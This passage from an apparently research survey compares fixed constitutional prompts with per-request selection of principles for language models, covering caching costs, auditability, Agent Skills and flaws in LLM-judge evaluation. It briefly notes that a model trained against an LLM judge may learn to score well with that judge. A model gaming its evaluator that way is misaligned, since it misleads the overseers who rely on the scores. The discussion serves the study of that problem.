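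Later work has tried to identify principles that a constitution can omit. *C3AI* (2025) describes a statistical selection that reduced 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 for training a model. Four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity, so even the reduced list may contain some overlap. Fifteen principles fit easily into a fixed prompt, and selecting among them for each request can improve little on including them all unless they are as demanding as Vasileva's constraints.

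A list written in advance cannot anticipate every case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges and cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that lawmakers don't know what situations will arise and have not fully decided what they want in situations they never considered. Courts fill in the details of a rule as they apply it to cases, and later judges look up the precedents that bear on a new case. If developers recorded decisions about difficult requests in the same way, the collection would soon outgrow a fixed prompt, and the model would need a way to find the relevant ones.

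### Cost and speed

A constant prompt benefits from *prompt caching*. The provider stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt, reuses it when a later request starts with exactly the same tokens, and usually charges much less for those tokens. Selected principles change from request to request, so the model has to process them each time.

Prices vary between providers and change often, so the table uses a round $3 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached tokens. It is based on a library of 100 principles of 40 tokens each and the earlier estimate of 400 tokens per rule for the applicability checks.

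| Arrangement | Tokens of guidance and checking per request | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole library, no caching | 4,000 | $12,000 |
| Whole library, cached | 4,000 | $1,200 |
| Five principles by similarity | 200 | $600 |
| Five principles by applicability checks | 40,200 | $120,600 |

With caching, the entire library costs only twice as much as five retrieved principles. In general, if cached tokens cost a fraction d of the normal price, a fixed prompt containing all N principles is cheaper than retrieving k of them when N < k/d. Here, that means a library of fewer than 5 / 0.1 = 50 principles. Caching saves less without regular traffic, because providers delete unused caches after a while.

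Selected principles can increase the computation needed for the rest of the prompt. If a program inserts them at the beginning, nothing after them matches the cache, and the model must reprocess the whole conversation at every turn. The program can avoid this by placing them after the constant instructions and the earlier messages.

Speed is harder to compare. Similarity retrieval usually takes a fraction of a second, but a selector that calls a language model delays the start of the answer. Long lists can also slow the answer itself. On IFScale, o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, took 12 seconds to write a report that had to include 10 keywords and 436 seconds with 250, while Claude 3.5 Haiku took 9 to 12 seconds at every length. o4-mini probably spent much of the extra time fitting all the words into the report, and a list of mostly irrelevant principles would not require that work. Reasoning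 and writing can also cost more than the prompt. Arize paid $37.51 for 92 calls to GPT-5.5, or about 41 cents each, far more than any arrangement in the table.

### What reviewers can check

Reviewers can read a fixed prompt once and know what guidance the model had for every answer. They can also rerun the same test requests after each change to the prompt. But they can't see which instructions the model acted on. Anand and Chattaraj point out that a model drops instructions without any error message.

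With selection, each answer has its own prompt. There are about 75 million ways to choose five principles from a hundred, so nobody can test them all. The system can log S(x), which helps when someone complains about a particular answer, but the log doesn't show which relevant principles were left out. For the dementia request, similarity retrieval would select medical caution and comfort. A reviewer skimming the log would probably find both reasonable, and only someone who knew the library well would notice that honesty was missing.

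Recording the principles that narrowly missed selection, with their scores, would reveal some omissions. But honesty ranked fifth out of six in the earlier example, so it might not appear among the near misses. A more reliable check is to have people mark the principles needed for each request in a random sample, then calculate how often the selector found each principle when it was needed. Separate rates are needed because a selector that finds 95% of needed principles overall may still miss a particular one most of the time.

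### A constant core with selected additions

A system can also combine the two approaches by always including a short core C and adding principles A(x) for each request:

S(x) = C ∪ A(x)

Whether a principle belongs in the core depends on how often requests need it, how often the selector would miss it and how serious a miss would be. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day, and honesty and medical caution each matter in 5% of them. If the selector finds honesty only half the time and medical caution 95% of the time, it will miss honesty 250 times a day and medical caution 25 times. Honesty should therefore go into the core, while medical caution can stay in the library unless 25 misses a day would be too dangerous.

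This division suits similarity retrieval because the core supplies the general principles that the search tends to miss. Those principles apply to many requests, so they are worth the space they take up in each prompt. For the dementia request, the core might supply honesty, comfort and plain formatting, and the search might add guidance on talking with people who have memory loss. The core also stays identical across requests, so caching it avoids most of the work of processing it again.

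The system by Vahdat and Vaezipoor works partly this way, since it delivers all formatting rules at the start of a task and adds other rules when their triggers occur. They did not test it against a fixed prompt that contains every rule. A core's main weakness is that it tends to grow. Each time an answer goes wrong, adding another permanent rule seems sensible, and eventually the core has the same problems as the long prompt it replaced.

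### Loading instructions on demand

The nearest thing to this design in widely used products is Agent Skills, a feature of Anthropic's Claude. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions called SKILL.md and, where needed, scripts and other resources. According to the documentation from Anthropic, loading has three stages:

1. At startup, the system prompt receives the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each.
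2. When a task matches a description, the model reads the full SKILL.md file.
3. The model opens further files only when it needs them.

The skills' names and descriptions form a constant core, and their instructions are the selected additions. Selection resembles an applicability check, but the answering model compares the task with all the descriptions at once. A company could use skills for values by writing one called "Talking about memory loss", described as guidance for people who care for someone with dementia. In practice, skills mostly contain procedures, such as how to fill in a type of document, and the task usually makes clear which one is needed.

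The core grows with the library, from about 5,000 tokens for 50 skills to 100,000 for 1,000. Larger collections need a separate search before the model sees any descriptions. *SkillRouter* (2026) tests such a search on about 80,000 skills and notes that an agent given the wrong shortlist has little chance to recover. In *SkillsVote* (2026), a search guided by GPT-5.5 on a library of 79,141 skills covered everything a task needed within ten suggestions for 62.7% of queries, compared with 46.7% for SkillRouter. The cost per query hardly rose between a library of 1,000 skills and the full collection.

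In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, agents also did better when skills were chosen in advance than when the agents had to decide what to load while working on the task. But the choice was final, so an agent could lack a skill it needed later. The paper proposes selecting again during the task. In a conversation about a father with dementia, this would mean searching again when his child mentions, several messages later, that he has stopped eating.

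## What the reported gains measure

Whether selection beats a fixed prompt also depends on what counts as a better answer. Papers in this field use "alignment" for three outcomes. Some test whether a model knows a rule, for instance by having it pick, from four options, the recommended way to respond to someone with memory loss. Most measure conformance, which is whether a reply follows a principle, such as the one about responding to the father's longing. The third outcome is whether people find the answer better, as when the child says the advice helped on the next visit.

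| Study | Outcome | Scored by | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Align on the Fly* (OPO) | Knowing rules | Answer key | 5,122 questions |
| ValuesRAG | Predicting people's opinions | Survey responses | Six regional surveys |
| Sun and colleagues (TAG) | Conformance, and applying rules to cases | LLM judge, style checker, answer key | 107 sentences, 164 functions, 156 sets of transactions |
| Zhan and colleagues (SPRI) | Conformance to expert guidance, and empathy | LLM judge | 30 posts |
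| Zhang and colleagues (NormCraft) | Conformance to reference norms | LLM judge; two people for 50 scenarios | 483 and 1,885 questions |
| *Reflect* | Conformance | LLM judge | 1,000 prompts |
| Bell and colleagues (Reflect-Reasoning) | Conformance | LLM judge; 162 people for a sample | Five models, three areas |
| Vahdat and Vaezipoor | Conformance to users' corrections | LLM judge and programs | 71 scenarios, five runs each |
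| Garg and colleagues (MemFail) | Applying a stored rule | LLM judge | 200 questions |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues (IFScale) | Conformance | Program | 20 models, 10 to 500 keywords |

SPRI's empathy score comes closest to measuring whether people find an answer better, but a language model assigned that score. None of these studies had people judge which answer to their own request helped them more.

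A model that does well on one measure may not do well on another. Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on 2,315 multiple-choice questions from a social studies benchmark. Without guidance, the 4B answering model got 94.0% right, but only 52.4% of its free-form replies on SafeWorld mentioned the reference norm. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap is only a rough sign that a model can know norms without using them.

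Zhang and colleagues trained the answering model on replies written by a stronger model that had been given the norms. This raised coverage on SafeWorld from 52.4% to 58.8% but lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 94.0% to 83.5%. Accuracy may have fallen because the training replies were all free text. Reporting only one of these scores would give a misleading picture of the method.

Higher-rated principles also do not always lead to better answers. On a held-out set, the LLM judge rated the norms from a trained 4B writer slightly higher than those from the trained 9B writer (0.848 and 0.828 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the 9B writer's norms led to higher-scoring replies on both SafeWorld and CultureBank.

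### When the judge reads the same principles

Bell and colleagues state that they want to measure conformance to the supplied principles, not to predict which answers people generally prefer. Their judge therefore reads the same principles as the answering model. In the notation used earlier, the score is

J(x, y, S(x))

where J is the judge. Because the selected principles S(x) shape both the answer and its evaluation, a bad choice of principles need not lower the score. The following scores for the dementia request are invented.

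| Selected principle | Reply | Conformance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formatting | Tells the child, in short paragraphs, to correct the father every time | 5 |
| Medical caution | Recommends seeing the father's doctor and says little else | 5 |
| Responding to his longing | Suggests talking about the mother, but also looking at photographs of her funeral | 3 |

The reply with the lowest score is probably the most useful one. A fixed list of principles at least holds every system to the same standard. Selecting principles for each request may hold two systems to different standards, which gives an advantage to the one that returns less demanding principles.

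Human raters do not remove this circularity if they receive the same instructions as the judge. In the Reflect-Reasoning study, 162 people saw the judge's own evaluation prompt. A majority of them preferred the trained model's answer in 85.3% of comparisons, and the judge preferred it in 91.3%. These results support the claim that the trained model's answers conform better to the principles, though the judge may be slightly biased. They do not show that people who had never seen the principles would prefer those answers. Individual raters agreed with the majority of the others in only 52% to 73% of cases, so people often disagree even about conformance.

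A model trained with an LLM judge may also learn to score well with that particular judge. Bell and colleagues reduced this risk by using GPT models in training and a Claude model for evaluation. They also trained one model, Tulu, using its original version as the judge. Tulu then won 89.2% of comparisons against a system prompt, compared with 94.7% after the standard training. Most of the gain therefore did not need a strong judge, although GPT-4.1 still wrote most of the examples in the first phase.

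Conformance scores can also favour answers that display a principle over answers that only follow it. In the prompts that *Reflect* uses for its version of Self-Refine, an answer gets the lowest score for a principle that is absent or barely detectable, and the top score only for exceptional depth and sophistication. A reply that opens with a paragraph about the importance of comfort might score higher than one that just comforts the child.

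A judge can avoid the circularity by using a standard that the pipeline did not choose. In the benchmark by Vahdat and Vaezipoor, each scenario has its own list of three to eight criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. The score is the total weight of the criteria the output meets divided by the total weight of those that apply. If the output fails a check that a program can run, the score is zero. If the memory system delivers the wrong rule, the criteria stay the same and the score falls. The reference norms in NormCraft's tests and the psychologists' texts in SPRI's test work similarly.

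These scores do test the choice of principles, but only against what the reference's writers considered right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a reference may omit other valid practices. For example, a reply that suggested singing the mother's favourite song would fail if the reference mentioned only photographs.

### When compliance is enough

A deployer could object that compliance is what matters. If a hospital's ethics committee has agreed on ten rules for an assistant, the hospital needs to know whether the assistant follows them. The committee has already considered the separate question of whether users would have chosen the same rules. Bell and colleagues' tests in finance and medicine are like this case because they use published standards of professional ethics.

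This is a good defence of conformance scores for a fixed list, but it does not extend to selection. The committee approved the list of ten rules, but it did not approve the selector's choice of three for a particular patient. If the judge sees only those three, it cannot detect that the selector left out a fourth that applies. The hospital could fix this by having the judge read all ten rules and mark those that do not apply.

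A model also should not comply with every list it receives. Bell and colleagues gave their models a constitution of deliberately harmful principles, and both the trained and the untrained models complied with harmful requests in only 0.2% to 0.4% of cases. They also used a constitution meant to induce bias. On questions whose text left the answer open, the untrained model had a bias score of 0.302 and the trained model scored −0.006, where 0 means no bias.

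Users may not have agreed to the principles either. In NormCraft's opening example, a norm about modest clothing changes a reply about sunscreen, and the reply would count as covering that norm whether or not the user wants to dress modestly. Zhang and colleagues warn that such guidance can present a common practice as an obligation, or conflict with what the user needs. They recommend letting users contest a norm and decline advice based on it, but a reply that respected such a refusal would count as a failure under a conformance score.

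### A placebo constitution

A model might improve just because its prompt contains a serious-looking list, regardless of what the list says. Medical trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. Balaji, Nema and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to constitutions in *Encoding Values*. They wrote seven of matched length, with ten principles each. Five express moral outlooks: intersectional feminism, ecological justice, ubuntu (an African philosophy that emphasises people's ties to one another), indigenous sovereignty and universal human rights. The sixth is neutral, and the seventh is a placebo made of random adjectives.

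Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout, answered 100 questions under each constitution, producing 2,800 replies. The questions covered everyday advice, policy, moral dilemmas and rewriting tasks. The researchers measured the replies' toxicity, their similarity in meaning to the ideas behind the constitution, and the share of words typical of that constitution. An LLM judge also gave a combined score for authenticity, helpfulness and safety.

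The moral constitutions consistently improved both alignment and judged quality without increasing toxicity, with the largest gains on morally charged questions. The placebo did not produce these gains. Balaji and colleagues report this in their abstract as a general finding, without saying how much of the effect the placebo reproduced on each metric.

The placebo is also a stricter control for some of these metrics than for others. The placebo's random adjectives include little vocabulary about ecology, so they are unlikely to make a reply more similar to writing on ecological justice. A model could improve on that metric, and on the share of typical words, just by repeating phrases from its prompt. A better control would be to score replies written under one moral constitution against the ideas behind another.

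The placebo matters most for the judge's combined score, which any careful-sounding text might have raised. Even for that score, its random adjectives could make replies worse and so make the moral constitutions look better by comparison. The neutral constitution is therefore the more important baseline. No replies were generated without a constitution, since four models answering 100 questions under each of seven constitutions account for all 2,800.

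Each constitution stayed the same for all 100 questions. The study therefore supports the claim that the content of principles matters, but it does not test whether choosing them for each request adds anything.

### One constitution, two verdicts

A list of principles does not specify how to combine them, so two judges can read the same list and reach different verdicts. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how often this happens. They inferred constitutions from three datasets of people's choices between answers, using the inverse method and six configurations of language models. They then applied each constitution to new pairs of answers in several ways, two of which matter most here:

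- A judge model read the whole constitution and chose an answer.
- A model decided separately for each principle which answer it favoured, or that it did not apply, and the answer with the most votes won.

Suppose answer A advises the child to tell the father the truth gently, and answer B advises talking about the mother without mentioning her death. Honesty and autonomy might favour A, comfort might favour B, and the other three principles might not apply. A would win the vote two to one. A judge that read the whole list might give comfort more weight and choose B.

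The two methods chose the same answer in 73.4% of cases. Random choices would match half the time, so this is about midway between chance and full agreement. Clifford and colleagues then refined the principles by discarding those that rarely applied or predicted people's choices badly, and by rewriting borderline ones using examples where they had succeeded or failed. Agreement rose to 78.4%, but each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

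Replacing the model that interprets the principles also changes the results. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured in about 72% of cases, compared with 80.5% when the same model ran twice. Refinement hardly changed the agreement between models. They agreed on *whether* a principle applied in 82.8% of cases. The models were judging pairs of finished answers, but if they disagree as often when matching principles to requests, switching the matcher in a system like TAG would change which principles reach the answering model.

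This limits what a comparison between two pipelines can establish. Let w₁ and w₂ be a pipeline's win rates against a rival under two ways of applying the principles, and let d be the share of comparisons on which the two ways disagree. Then

|w₁ − w₂| ≤ d

With d at about 27%, a pipeline that wins 60% of comparisons under one method could win as few as 33% under the other. The actual difference will usually be much smaller, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. But many leads in this field are only a few points, so a different judge could reverse them.

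Researchers who compare pipelines should therefore use the same judge model, judge prompt and method of combining principles, and check whether the ranking stays the same when any of them changes. Scores from different papers are not comparable. For example, *Reflect* averages separate ratings for each principle, while the main results for Reflect-Reasoning come from one verdict on the whole list.

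Clifford and colleagues suggest that a judge model fills the gaps in a vague constitution with its own preferences. A simple test could have the judge compare the same two answers again under unrelated principles. If it picks the same answer again, the principles probably have little effect on its verdict.

### Random principles of equal length

To credit a gain to selection, researchers need to show that other principles would not have worked as well. The share of the gain that random principles reproduce is

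(random − none) / (selected − none)

Few studies report the numbers needed for this calculation, but Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein do for their test on airline and retail rules. A randomly chosen statement produced 29% of the gain from the most similar one [(0.315 − 0.206) / (0.580 − 0.206) = 0.29], perhaps only because the model had always seen a statement in training.

Unsuitable principles can also do harm, as the guidance on greeting Saudi clients did in SPRI's test. A study that compared selected principles only with random ones would then exaggerate the benefit of selection, so it also needs a condition without principles.

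Random principles should also be as long as the selected ones, because length may affect scores. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) rewrote a statement of values about openness as moral rules, as outcomes to pursue and as virtues. On average, agents with any of the three new versions scored higher than agents without values, but 1% to 2% lower than agents with the original. Every new version was longer than the original, so the paper could not attribute the difference to the moral framing alone.

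*Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes a more careful control. The study uses texts based on ethical principles to change how a model behaves, and compares them with a second set produced from 25 principles about careful work in areas such as cooking, textiles and astronomy. The researchers excluded conflicts between people from the control texts, since these would have reintroduced ethical content. They also matched the style of the two sets. Openings such as "This assistant..." were at first much more common in the control texts (60% against 11%), so the researchers limited them to the rate in the ethical texts.

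This control is stricter than random adjectives because advice about careful work is sensible and could improve a model on its own. The match is imperfect because the control had 3,000 scenarios and the ethical set had 4,000. A study of selection could apply the same idea by giving the model a well-written principle meant for a different request. For the dementia request, it could use a principle of the same length about encouraging a student who has failed an exam.

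### Equal computation for the baseline

Selecting, writing and checking principles all take computation that a simple baseline does not use. TAG uses roughly 50,000 tokens to select neutrality rules for a single sentence, by the earlier estimate of 400 tokens per check. The same number of tokens could be used to generate perhaps ten rewrites with the all-rules prompt and keep the best one. This might erase TAG's lead of two to five sentences, but nobody has tested it.

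Reflect-Reasoning used an average of 2,148 tokens per request, compared with 961 for the plain system prompt, and generated about six times as many output tokens. Its wins over the system prompt may therefore be partly due to the extra text it generated. The comparison with prompted revision is fairer because that baseline used more tokens in total than Reflect-Reasoning.

Bell and colleagues also checked whether their judge preferred longer answers. They looked only at cases where both systems revised their drafts and the trained model's final answer was shorter. The trained model's win rates stayed largely the same, so length is an unlikely explanation for its advantage.

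Zhang and colleagues gave one baseline the same number of model calls as NormCraft by having the answering model reason about the request before replying. But NormCraft's calls were more expensive, because its norm writer was a larger model. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the difference in cost or delay.

### Raters who do not see the principles

The raters in NormCraft's and TAG's evaluations did not know which system had written each answer, so they could not favour one, but they still judged the answers by a given norm or rule. A test of whether one answer is better should show raters only the request and the two answers. None of the studies in the table includes such a test.

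People's judgments can differ considerably from a judge model's even when both use the same reference. On 50 SafeWorld scenarios, NormCraft's judge model scored the fine-tuned answering model at 64% coverage and the unguided one at 52%, a difference of 12 points. The two human raters put the figures at 55% and 51%, a difference of 4 points.

Conformance may be an even weaker guide to what people prefer. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, a judge model that followed the refined constitutions matched people's choices in 65.5% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Those constitutions were built to explain choices of the same kind, so principles from another source might do worse. People's choices are also inconsistent, which limits how well any list of principles could predict them.

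Raters who do not see the principles can also misjudge answers. They may prefer a longer or more flattering answer, and someone with no experience of dementia might like a convincing story about the mother being out shopping. Their preference should therefore not overrule a professional standard. But if a pipeline scores well on conformance and these raters prefer the baseline, there is reason to suspect that the selected principles did not suit the requests.

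Raters also usually have no personal experience of the problem, so the person who asked would be a better judge of the answer. Vahdat and Vaezipoor describe an earlier system, PRELUDE, that learns from users' edits and tries to reduce how much they have to change its drafts. Measuring the amount of editing requires no written principles, but it suits emails and summaries better than personal advice. The child of a father with dementia would not edit the reply, so a study would have to ask some days later whether the advice had helped.
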